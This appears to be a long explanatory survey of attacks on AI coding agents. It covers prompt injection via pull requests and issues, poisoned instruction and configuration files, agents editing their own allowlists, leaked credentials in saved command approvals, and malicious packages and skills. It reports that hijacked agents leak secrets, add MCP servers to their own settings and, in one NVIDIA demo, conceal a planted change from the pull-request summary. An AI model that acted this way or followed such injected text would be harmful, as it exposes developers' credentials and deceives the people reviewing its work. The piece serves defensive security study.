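SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the three demonstrations. A pull request title was enough to make Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review extract credentials and report them as a security finding or write them to the job's log. An issue title and a series of comments led Google's Gemini CLI Action to publish its full API key. Both workflows started automatically.

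The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent used a comment that the formatted page didn't display, and a person had to assign the issue to Copilot. According to ThreatCluster's copy of Guan's post, GitHub had added three protections around the model: it filtered environment variables, scanned output for secrets and restricted network access with a firewall. Guan got past all three. As in the attack on GitHub's MCP server, the stolen data left through GitHub itself.

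All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid rewards. Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500. Anthropic rated the problem critical and blocked one of its agent's tools. Google added warnings to its agent's standing instructions. GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

Guan objects that the fixes from Anthropic and Google leave the agents with far more access than they need. He has a point, because an agent that reviews code for security problems has to read files and post a comment, but it doesn't obviously need a general shell in an environment that holds the project's secrets. He believes his method would still work on Anthropic's agent with a different payload, but he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix.

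### Flaws in the vendors' own pipelines

Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, tested the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran in their own repositories with default settings, so vendors cannot blame attacks like these on customers who configured the agent badly. He presented the full attacks in August 2026 at Black Hat USA, a security conference. Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that each harness marked something as safe at one stage, and a later component used it with more authority than that decision had accounted for.

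Meged broke Anthropic's GitHub action three times, each time after a patch for the previous flaw:

- The harness ran 23 checks on shell commands. They treated one part of a git command as harmless text, but git treated it as the name of a program to run.
- After Anthropic removed general shell access, the harness still approved a list of commands automatically because they only read files. The rule that confined such commands to the project folder covered only some of them.
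- Once Anthropic had closed the channel through which the secrets left, Meged found another in the list of websites that the agent could visit without approval. One of them, Hugging Face, shows public download counts for the AI models it hosts, so a visit can leak information even if the agent uploads nothing.

According to an attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, Anthropic at first considered the file-reading flaw outside its threat model. That position is easier to defend on a laptop, where the developer could open the same files anyway. On a build runner, a stranger may be steering the agent, and the files may include the project's secrets.

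Google's harness gave each command a copy of the environment variables with the secrets removed, but the operating system still let the command read the original variables of the program that had launched it. The harness also checked its list of permitted commands only when it set up the shell tool, not when it ran a command.

Novee had already reported another flaw in Gemini CLI in the spring. When the program ran unattended, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in, so a stranger could supply a configuration file that ran commands before the sandbox started. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google fixed this in April, and that projects that run the program unattended must now specify which folders it trusts. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 on version 4 of CVSS, a standard severity scale, but 7.8 on version 3. Witts reports the score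 of 10 for the environment-variable flaw instead, so press coverage may have merged the two findings.

In OpenAI's repository, one job ran Codex twice to find duplicate issues. The first run read an issue written by a stranger and had no GitHub token. An ordinary program checked the first run's answer, and the second run used a token to apply a label. Both runs worked in the same folder, so an attacker could make the first run write an AGENTS.md file that the second would load as instructions. Like Cline's build cache, the shared folder let a process with few privileges write data that a more privileged process would later read.

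OpenAI moved the two runs into separate jobs with separate copies of the project and made the sandbox read-only. It now also documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, according to Underhill (2026) in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. Witts writes that the vendors have patched all the flaws. The patches fix the vendors' own code, but OpenAI's change doesn't alter workflows that other organisations have built on the same design, and Underhill warns that those may still be vulnerable. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* reports that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed the flaws.

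### GitInject's tests on real pipelines

Guan and Meged were looking for attacks that worked, so their results don't show how often such attacks fail. Isbarov and colleagues recorded both successes and failures when they ran eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline.

For each run, GitInject creates a new GitHub repository, installs the workflow, submits an issue or pull request that contains the attack, checks what changed in the repository, and then deletes it. The researchers ran each attack five times. When the goal was to make the agent overlook a flaw, a second model judged the agent's review, and the researchers checked each verdict themselves.

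The tests used real repositories because simulated ones can give the wrong result. GitHub's standard step for copying a project onto the runner also saves the job's token in the project's git settings. A simulated runner has no such token, so an agent that obeys the attacker finds nothing to steal, and the simulator records a failed attack. Of 14 combinations of attack, model and task that succeeded on GitHub, the benchmark AgentDojo missed 10, and two others, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all 14. A simulator could also record a success for an attack that GitHub would block. One attack moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but when it came from a stranger's account, GitHub's rules prevented the job from starting.

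An attacker can put text in the description of a pull request or issue, or in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, that a pull request adds to the project. In the second case, the job copies the proposed version of the project onto the runner, and the harness loads the file as the owner's guidance before the review begins, even though no maintainer has accepted the file.

| Model | Attacks that worked from a description | Attacks that worked from an added instruction file |
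|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

One of the two instruction-file attacks steals a credential, but the other needs no credential or shell access. In the second attack, the pull request adds a security module that leaks information through timing when it compares secret values. It also adds a CLAUDE.md file with a note to the reviewer that a separate team handles such comparisons. Claude found the flaw when the file was absent, but reported only unrelated problems when it was included.

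GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from workflows triggered by a stranger's pull request. Security guidance recommends keeping that setting so that a stranger's code can't run with the project's privileges. The results show that this protection is weaker for workflows that run agents, because an agent can follow a stranger's text even if the stranger's code never runs. The setting still protects stored secrets such as the Gemini API key, so the researchers had to switch Google's workflow to a less restrictive trigger before they could steal it.

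The wording of the file seems to matter little. The researchers had a model rewrite each attack ten times and tested the versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version placed in an instruction file worked, while none placed in a description did. Forged reasoning, by contrast, lost most of its effect when researchers reworded it. The two instruction-file attacks also worked in all five runs on the rival code host GitLab and on Hugging Face.

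The zeros for the Claude models in the first column may make them look more resistant than they are. Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions in an issue title in all of Khan's attempts, and Guan hijacked Anthropic's review agent with a pull request title. These tests differed from GitInject's in versions, workflows and requests. GitInject's descriptions asked the agent to reveal a token or approve a change, whereas Khan's title asked it to install a package, which is a routine step in software work. Each zero also comes from only five runs, which according to the researchers is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43.4%.

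Isbarov and colleagues also tried several protections against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary reviews:

| Protection | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Not saving the GitHub token on the runner | 6 | 5 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Removing Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
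| The three measures above together | 2 | 4 |
| Running the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four measures together | 0 | 3 |

Not saving the token is the easiest choice because it takes one line in the workflow and didn't prevent any reviews in this test. Removing Markdown files works because the tested instruction files were all in that format, but the filter would miss other kinds of configuration, which agents increasingly load. With the first three measures in place, an attacker could still use the pull request description to get the reviewer to approve a flaw. They could also increase the project's bill by submitting very long pull requests, which the researchers estimate would cost up to $1.11 each.

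The filter for trusted authors stops all nine attacks only because it prevents the agent from reviewing contributions from strangers, and the project may have installed the agent for that purpose. Maintainers could instead approve each run by hand. This blocks an attack if they reject the run, but if they approve it, the agent is as exposed as before.

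## Malicious and writable configuration files

In GitInject's tests, planted text worked far more often in an instruction file than in a pull request description. Other kinds of configuration file can be more dangerous because they take effect without the model having to follow planted instructions.

Executable configuration is a settings file whose entries run programs or change permissions when the harness applies them directly. Some harnesses also keep their settings where the agent can edit them, so a hijacked agent can give itself more authority.

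| File | Who normally writes it | When it takes effect | Approval beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The project's maintainers, or a developer who copies one from the web | When the harness adds it to the prompt | Usually none for the text, though commands it leads to may need approval |
| Executable configuration in a project | The project's maintainers | When the developer opens the project or starts the agent there | A dialog asking whether the developer trusts the project |
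| Settings the agent can edit | The developer, or the harness when it saves the developer's choices | Immediately, or when a tool next reads the file | Only if the harness asks before the agent edits that file |

An attacker can supply an instruction file or project settings by publishing a repository for others to clone. A malicious package can also write an instruction file when it is installed.

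### Instruction files

Developers often copy instruction files from public collections. One collection of rule files for Cursor has more than 33,000 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) took five files from it and tested what happens when someone adds a harmful instruction. The paper's automated test system, AIShellJack, produced the earlier example of an agent searching a disk for cloud keys.

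The paper defines the attack in these terms:

- *t* is a coding task, and *I<sub>t</sub>* is the developer's instruction for it.
- *C* is the codebase the agent works on.
- *R* is the set of external resources the developer brings in, such as rule files.
- *P<sub>payload</sub>* is the attacker's text, which the attacker embeds in *R*.
- *P<sub>cmd</sub>* is an unauthorised terminal command.

The attacker can change *R* but has no access to the developer's machine. The attack succeeds if the agent runs *P<sub>cmd</sub>* while completing *t*. This definition therefore excludes attacks that only persuade the agent to write insecure code.

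The researchers built 314 payloads from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small tests for security software. Each test corresponds to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers have used, and the payloads covered 70 of these techniques. They removed words like "adversary" from the descriptions and presented each action as a mandatory first step for debugging. Most payloads described a goal and left the agent to work out the command.

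In each test, AIShellJack opened a project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, loaded the poisoned rule file and asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules. It then recorded the commands the agent ran in the next three minutes. These are the results for one TypeScript project:

| Editor and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
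| Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Attacks on Cursor's automatic mode succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time across the five projects. Payloads aimed at credentials succeeded 68.2% of the time on average. The harness seems to matter a good deal, since Claude 4 Sonnet carried out the attack 17 percentage points more often in Cursor than in Copilot.

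The commands ran without confirmation because the researchers had switched on automatic approval in both editors. They argue that many developers do the same, which is plausible. But the figures don't show how often an attack would succeed against someone who reads each request. The success rates also include commands that only partly achieved the attacker's aim. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. Applying that share to Cursor's 83.4% gives a full success rate of about 75%.

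The framing of the payload also mattered. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, the standard version succeeded 15 times. Without the heading that made the action mandatory, it succeeded at most once, even when the debugging excuse remained. The developer's request made little difference, and the attack worked 18 times out of 20 when that request was unrelated to the rules. Each test ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

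Liu and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that would work without terminal access. They told the agent to put the harmful commands in a source file, which the developer might later run during normal work. The agent wrote a file containing the harmful pattern in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). This weakens the case for relying on command approval alone, although the researchers did not measure how many developers would run the file without reading it.

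AIShellJack's tests used models and editor versions from mid-2025 that have since been replaced, so 41–84% is not an estimate of today's risk. In GitInject's newer tests, only the latest Claude and GPT models resisted the instruction-file attacks, which is some evidence of improvement, though from just two attacks. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a 2026 attack that ran code through Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and through Codex with GPT-5.5. The user only had to ask the agent to assess the code of a third-party library. This demonstration shows that newer models can still fail, but it doesn't provide a rate to compare with AIShellJack's.

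### Project settings that run programs

Claude Code can read project settings from a file in the repository. This lets teams share one setup, but whoever controls the repository also controls the file. Check Point Research describes these files as an attack surface in its work on running code and stealing API tokens through Claude Code projects.

Executable configuration can name an MCP server for the harness to start, or define hooks, which are commands the harness runs at set points in a session. In both cases the harness starts the program, so a malicious program would run even if the model ignored every injected instruction.

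The main safeguard is the trust dialog, which asks the developer to confirm that they trust a project before its settings take effect. The dialog works only if the harness waits for the answer. In CVE-2025-65099, a malicious project configuration file caused Claude Code to run code before the dialog appeared. According to Liu and colleagues, the developer didn't have to type a prompt, grant a permission or enable automatic approval. They list similar flaws in Codex, Cursor and the Zed editor, many of which also took effect before a startup warning.

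A 2026 flaw in Claude Code let a repository suppress the dialog. According to GitLab's advisory database, Claude Code used the repository's settings to determine its permission mode before it checked whether to show the dialog. A malicious repository could select a mode that bypasses permission checks, and Claude Code would then skip the dialog without notifying the developer. Anthropic fixed the order of these steps.

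Even when the dialog appears on time, the developer may not know what they are agreeing to. Adversa AI, a security company, reports that recent versions of Claude Code display the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" but don't list the programs that will start. A repository can include an MCP server along with a setting that approves it in advance. Pressing Enter once then starts the server outside any sandbox, with the developer's full privileges, before the model calls any tools.

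Whether this counts as a flaw depends on what "trust" covers. A developer who answers yes has, in a sense, accepted the project's settings. But people often clone a project just to read it or ask an agent how it works, and they could reasonably answer yes without realising that this starts a program. Adversa found that Claude Code blocked some other project settings or put them behind a separate red warning, so Anthropic already treats some settings as too dangerous for this dialog. A setting that starts an arbitrary program seems to need at least as much protection. Claude Code skips the dialog when it runs unattended, as in build pipelines, so the wording makes no difference there.

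Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, had a similar problem. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes how the assistant's VS Code extension automatically loaded MCP servers from project files, so opening a malicious repository was enough to run the attacker's code and expose the developer's cloud credentials. Amazon has fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-12957.

### Settings the agent can change

A harness that requires approval before running commands usually keeps an allowlist of commands that are exempt. If the agent can edit that list, an attacker can bypass approval by having the agent add a command to the list before running it.

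In 2025, Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could be tricked into changing its own configuration. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Amp stored its command allowlist and MCP servers in the user's VS Code settings file, and could write files outside the project without approval. The researcher hid an instruction in a comment in a small C program. When the user asked Amp to explain the program, the agent added a new MCP server to the settings file. Amp started the server immediately, and it opened the calculator, a common harmless way to prove that an attacker can run code. An injected instruction could also have added specific commands to the allowlist, or a wildcard to permit all commands.

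Amp required approval to run some commands but not to edit the file that determined which commands needed it. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within a few days of the report in July 2025.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose contributors include Embrace The Red, explains this kind of failure with an older security term, the trusted computing base, which is the part of a system that has to work correctly for the rest to be secure. It includes the policy that states what is allowed and the component that enforces it. Amp's settings file was part of that policy, and the agent could tamper with it. The paper argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted and not let outside content expand its permissions. For settings files, this could mean making them read-only to the agent.

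Moving the file is a weaker solution because the agent may be able to write to the new location too. Kiro, Amazon's coding environment, originally kept its list of trusted commands in the project folder, where the agent could edit it without approval. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reports that Amazon moved the list to the user's profile in August 2025. But Amp's settings were already in the user's profile, and its agent could still edit them.

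Intezer (2026) demonstrated a related attack on Kiro. A user asked Kiro to fetch a web page and follow its instructions, then approved the fetch. Hidden text on the page told the agent to add an MCP server to a settings file in the home directory, which it did without asking again. Kiro automatically reloaded the file and started the attacker's program. Asking Kiro to follow the page's instructions made the attack easier, but the user would still have expected the page to help with setup, not to install a program.

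All of these attacks produced an immediate effect, which an attentive developer might notice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Attack*, a separate team from the one behind AIShellJack, studied how an attacker could delay the effect and repeat it. They assume a fairly careful developer, who watches what the agent does and would refuse an obviously harmful command. The attack has two stages:

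1. **Infection.** The developer asks the agent to configure something, and the agent reads a guide that the attacker has published. The guide includes a configuration entry with a hidden command, and the agent copies it into a project or editor settings file. The developer sees an edit to a configuration file, which is what they asked for.
2. **Persistence.** Later, the developer builds the project or uses the feature that depends on the file. The tool runs the attacker's command in the background, and does so again each time.

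The paper relies on the observation that developers rarely reopen a configuration file once it works. More than half of the users surveyed said they delegated configuration tasks to agents. The researchers tested nine combinations of agent and editor and got the payload into a configuration file in all nine. They achieved full command execution in every agent except Cursor. These demonstrations don't show how often the attack would fail against ordinary users. Two major vendors had acknowledged the reports by the time the researchers submitted the paper.

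A command in a build file keeps running after the agent's session closes and the computer restarts. The earlier count of repository-hours assumed an attacker who could only steer the agent, and who therefore lost access when its one-hour session ended. If the developer commits the file, the command can also run on the machines of colleagues who build the project, including those who don't use a coding agent.

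### How common risky settings are

Demonstrations don't show how many real projects have settings that an attacker could use. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 scan for some of these settings in 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Of the repositories, 2,660 were setups that combined at least two kinds of agent component, and 511 were collections of skills (downloadable folders of instructions and scripts).

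They counted three kinds of security exposure in the setups:

| Setting | Setups | Share of all setups |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP server package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% |
| A skill that approves a broad range of tools in advance | 101 | 3.8% |
| Permission to run almost any command, or a program that can do so | 67 | 2.5% |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% |

A package with no fixed version is a risk because the harness may start a different program after the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's token, releases an update, even if the developer's configuration file doesn't change. Among the 1,063 setups with MCP configuration, 24.5% had at least one such entry. The researchers' total of 475 setups (17.9%) also includes formatting problems, such as a missing description, so the 15.4% figure is more relevant to security.

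The labels came from a scanner that flagged possible problems and a second script, written by the same team, that checked them. When the two disagreed or the context mattered, a model, recorded as Claude Fable 5.1, decided whether to count the finding. One of the researchers then reviewed the results by hand and agreed with 93.3% of the labels overall, but with only 70.7% of those the model decided. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.23 for the model's cases.

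That is a weak result for the model as a judge, but it barely affects the totals. The researchers would have counted 474 setups if they had rejected every disputed case and 488 if they had accepted every one. Errors shared by both programs are a bigger concern. Both had treated broad permission to use `find`, a file-search program, as permission to run anything, because `find` can launch other programs. Claude Code doesn't automatically approve those uses, according to its documentation. The researchers removed 62 findings after noticing this, but similar mistakes could remain.

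The study examined the settings declared in the files but did not test whether anyone could exploit them. A broad permission may be deliberate, and a sandbox may limit its effect. The sample also favours projects that advertise their agent tooling, and the researchers excluded 1,633 candidates that contained only instruction files. The 15.4% figure is therefore best read as the share of these setups that deserve a closer look, and it does not measure how many repositories contain malicious instructions.

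### Secrets saved with command approvals

Configuration files can also leak credentials without an attack. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule in a local settings file in the project folder. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows that the rule can contain the exact command, including any password or token in plain text.

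Apiiro, an application security company, searched public GitHub repositories for this file between 1 and 3 November 2026. It found 104,185 current copies, of which 1,122 (1.1%) held at least one secret, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, and others included 43 SSH logins and 23 Amazon cloud keys. Apiiro reproduced the problem with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 and attributed it to Claude Code, not to the models.

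Two totals from Apiiro have appeared in press coverage, and GitGuardian, another security company, published a third count a few days later. They cover different things:

| Count | What it covers | Secrets found |
|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, local settings files | Current public copies | 1,379 distinct secrets in 1,122 files |
| Apiiro, all file types | The above plus older versions, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |
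| GitGuardian | Everything uploaded from January 2025 to 7 November 2026, including files since removed | 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects |

Apiiro did not test whether the credentials it found still worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that 5,343 of the credentials GitGuardian found (about 17%) still worked when detected. GitGuardian also found that monthly leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, but it doesn't know why.

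To keep the file private, Claude Code adds it to the developer's personal list of files for git to ignore when it creates the file. But Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains that this list stays on one machine. It doesn't protect the file if the developer clones the project elsewhere, if someone has already committed the file, or if the folder becomes a repository later.

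Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that because the harness excludes the file on creation, people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand. GitGuardian disputes this. In about 3,000 cases it reviewed, every secret was in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. This doesn't prove how each file reached GitHub, but it makes it unlikely that most were handwritten. Apiiro also found that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. So the agent seems to have helped publish many of these secrets, probably when developers made ordinary requests to commit their work.

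Cherny said that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem, and recommended auto mode and code hosts' secret scanners. He agreed with a reader that auto mode could save secrets in the same way. Scanners help, but two popular ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 files (19%). They look mainly for recognisable key formats, so they can miss a password typed into a command, which can be any word.

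The same file leaks through other channels. Lakera, a security company, monitored about 46,500 npm packages and found the local settings file in 428 of them, with credentials in 33 files. GitGuardian found 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, a service for distributing packaged software, including one token that appeared in 559 versions of the same image. Deleting the file from the project doesn't remove the published copies or those in the git history, so the owner has to revoke the credential and issue a new one.

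## Poisoned packages, skills and plugins

The packages that Lakera examined leaked their publishers' secrets. Packages can also steal secrets from the people who install them, because installing software often runs a stranger's code.

### What happens when someone installs a package

Most software projects depend on packages that other people wrote. When a developer or an agent installs them, a package manager reads the project's list of dependencies, looks up each name in a registry such as npm and downloads the package. It then does the same for the packages those packages need, so a list of ten names can bring in hundreds of packages.

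Many package managers then run install scripts, which packages include for legitimate reasons such as compiling a component for the developer's type of processor. These scripts run under the developer's account, as the package manager does, so a script that only needs a compiler can still read SSH keys and cloud logins.

Turning off install scripts solves only part of the problem, because the rest of the package's code still runs when someone builds, tests or starts the project, usually under the same account.

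Poisoned packages were a threat before coding agents existed, but agents give attackers more options. Malicious code can use an agent already on the machine or leave instructions for it to follow. A stranger can lead the agent to download harmful code that the developer never asked for. An attacker can also tamper with the skills, plugins and editor extensions that the agent depends on.

### Malware that uses the developer's own agent

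Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects. In 2025, someone published malicious versions of its packages, in an incident known as "s1ngularity". Ganesan reports that the malware collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. It started AI command-line tools that the developers had already installed and made them search for secrets.

The malware was already running as the developer, so it could start the agent and give it a request just as the developer would. Unlike in the usual prompt injection, the request arrives as the user's own, so training a model to ignore commands in tool output doesn't protect against it. The attack can still fail if the model refuses the request or the harness blocks the search.

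The malware could have read the same files without an agent, but a conventional program needs a list of places to look or patterns to match. An agent can search for anything that resembles a credential, as Cursor did when Liu and colleagues asked it for cloud keys. The total of 2,349 doesn't separate what the agents found from what the malware's own code found, so the incident shows that attackers have tried this method but not how much they gained from it. Ganesan's explanation of the root cause, that any local process could read the tokens and keys on disk, would also apply to a machine with no agent.

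Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in 2025 and 2026, shows what an attacker can do with stolen publishing tokens:

1. A developer installs an infected package.
2. The worm steals the developer's npm and GitHub tokens.
3. It uses them to publish infected versions of the packages that the developer maintains.
4. Other developers install those packages, and the process repeats.

An agent that installs packages on a maintainer's machine can start this process without the maintainer choosing the package, although none of the steps requires an agent. Ganesan attributes the spread to long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. A stolen token of this kind also made the unauthorised Cline release possible, although that release didn't spread itself.

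Stores for editor extensions have the same weakness. Many coding agents run as extensions, and several editors get extensions from Open VSX, a store run by the Eclipse Foundation. In October 2025, Wiz found that developers had accidentally left publishing tokens for extensions in public repositories. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) confirmed that a small number of Open VSX tokens had leaked and that attackers could have used them to publish or modify extensions. According to The Hacker News' *Eclipse Foundation Revokes Leaked Open VSX Tokens Following Wiz Discovery* (2025), the foundation revoked the tokens, shortened the lifetime of new ones and gave them a prefix that scanners can recognise.

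The foundation also removed extensions from the GlassWorm malware campaign. It objected to calling GlassWorm a self-replicating worm because the malware had to steal developers' credentials before it could spread. By that standard, Shai-Hulud might not count as a worm either. The more useful distinction is whether the malware publishes new copies automatically, because a program can use a stolen token long before the token's owner notices and revokes it.

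### A library that writes the agent's instructions

A malicious package can also influence an agent that the developer starts later. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates this with Codex and a small program that prints "Hello, World!" and uses a library NVIDIA's researchers wrote for the test. The developer asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI", and Codex began the task in a new, isolated environment where the agent had no internet access.

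1. The build step runs the library's code. The program is written in Go, whose package manager doesn't run install scripts, so downloading the library has no effect by itself.
2. The library checks for an environment variable that is present in Codex's environment. If it doesn't find the variable, it behaves normally, so a developer who tests it on a laptop sees nothing unusual.
3. If it finds the variable, it writes an AGENTS.md file in the project.
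4. Codex reads the file as the project's own guidance. The file directs it to add a five-minute pause to the program, ignore the developer's request and describe the pull request as if it contained only the requested change.
5. Codex adds the pause, along with a comment that asks AI summarisers not to mention it.

OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack doesn't significantly increase the risk from a dependency that is already compromised. This account comes from a summary labeled as AI-generated on NVIDIA's page, so OpenAI's original wording may have been more qualified.

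OpenAI has a point. NVIDIA also states that the attacker must already be able to run code in the environment. A library that can write AGENTS.md can also edit the program directly, and on a laptop that holds credentials it can steal them, so the attacker gains little by steering the agent in that case.

The argument is weaker for an isolated environment like the one in the demonstration. Such an environment may contain no useful credentials and give the library no way to send data out, but the agent can still produce a pull request. The library could change the source code itself, but the agent might notice an unexplained edit or leave it out of the pull request. The planted AGENTS.md file instead gets the agent to make the change and hide it from the summary. The change could also stay in the project after the developer removes the library. After Meged's findings, OpenAI documented AGENTS.md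 as an untrusted input, which seems hard to reconcile with treating the file as a minor detail of a compromised dependency.

The demonstration used a harmless change, and NVIDIA doesn't give a success rate. A reviewer who read the code would see the pause and the odd comment, so the concealment works only on someone who relies on the summary.

### Code that the agent fetches for the attacker

In the Nx and NVIDIA cases, the malicious code was in the package from the start. Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), a security research programme, built a repository that leads an agent to fetch the harmful part from elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes the attack, which targets agents such as Claude Code:

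1. The developer asks the agent to set up the project, and the agent follows ordinary instructions in the README.
2. A Python package fails the first time the agent uses it. The error message recommends an initialisation command.
3. The agent runs the command to fix the error.
4. The command starts a script that looks up a text record for an internet domain that the attacker controls, then runs the contents of that record as a command.
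5. The command gives the attacker a live connection to the machine with the developer's privileges.

Nothing in these instructions is unusual for an agent. Projects often need an extra setup step, and developers want agents to recover from errors without asking for help. The attacker can exploit the agent's helpfulness without forging a user message or a maintainer's comment.

The repository contains a script that runs whatever command a stranger's server returns. The command is downloaded only when the script runs, so a scanner that examines the repository can't find the command, which makes the attack harder to detect than ordinary malware. Help Net Security reports that the repository doesn't contain "a single line of malicious code". That is true of the command, but a careful reviewer should still consider the script suspicious.

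0DIN recommends that agents show developers what a command will execute, not just the command itself. This would help if the harness followed the chain as far as the script. But the harness couldn't reliably show the final step in advance, because the attacker can change the record at any time and could return something harmless during the check. 0DIN's test was a proof of concept, with no reported victims.

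An agent can also install harmful code without any instruction from the attacker. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, because they produce names that fit the pattern of real ones. An attacker can register a harmful package under such a name and wait for an agent to install it. This works only if models invent the same name repeatedly. Attackers can find these names by asking popular models the programming questions that developers ask and seeing which invented names recur. Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't help once the attacker has registered the name.

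A flaw in several AI code editors shows how readily people install extensions that their tools recommend. Cursor, Windsurf, Antigravity and Trae are all built on Microsoft's editor, VS Code, and inherited its list of recommended extensions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that some of these extensions existed in Microsoft's store but not in Open VSX, so anyone could have registered the missing names there. Koi, a security company, registered several of them first and uploaded harmless placeholders. According to Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, the placeholder for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, received more than 500 installs even though it had no icon and its description called it a placeholder.

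These names came from an old list, not a model, so the 500 installs don't measure how often agents install invented packages. They do suggest that people pay little attention to a listing when their editor recommends it. An agent that installs packages automatically may not give anyone the chance to check the listing.

### Skills that expose credentials

Developers also install skills, which combine instructions for the model with scripts for the agent to run. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a marketplace that listed 170,226 in February 2026.

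The researchers first searched the skills' text and code for signs of risky credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each one with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials, each with its own marker so they could trace a leak to a particular skill. Each candidate ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hidden command in the material it processed, such as an instruction in a web page to reveal an API key. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak.

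They confirmed problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 exposed credentials through negligence and 83 were malicious. Many had more than one flaw, and the total was 1,708 separate issues. The negligent skills accounted for 1,371 of them:

| How negligent skills exposed credentials | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, debugging output and service responses | 1,007 | 73.5% |
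| Credentials written into the skill itself | 249 | 18.2% |
| Unsafe handling, such as passwords in command-line arguments | 110 | 8.0% |
| Leftover files, such as command histories and caches | 5 | 0.4% |

Logging is a common cause of credential leaks because when an agent runs a script, the printed output goes into the model's prompt. A developer may have printed a token only to check that a login worked, which does little harm in their own terminal. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and the refresh token that can obtain new ones. An attacker can then use an injected instruction to make the agent repeat the tokens from its prompt, without having to find or open a credential file.

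A token that appears in the prompt has not yet been stolen. Chen and colleagues found that 68 of the 520 skills sent credentials to an attacker-controlled address. They also report that 466 skills (89.6%) leaked credentials during normal execution, but their own classification suggests a lower figure. Only 283 (54.4%) leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one ordinary run and qualified because of the runs with hostile text.

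About 72% of the cases with credentials written into the skill had signs of AI assistance in their change history, such as references to Claude or Copilot. Chen and colleagues take this to indicate that AI coding tools spread insecure habits. They may be right, but they don't report how many of the safe skills also had such signs. The figure could simply reflect how often people use AI to write skills.

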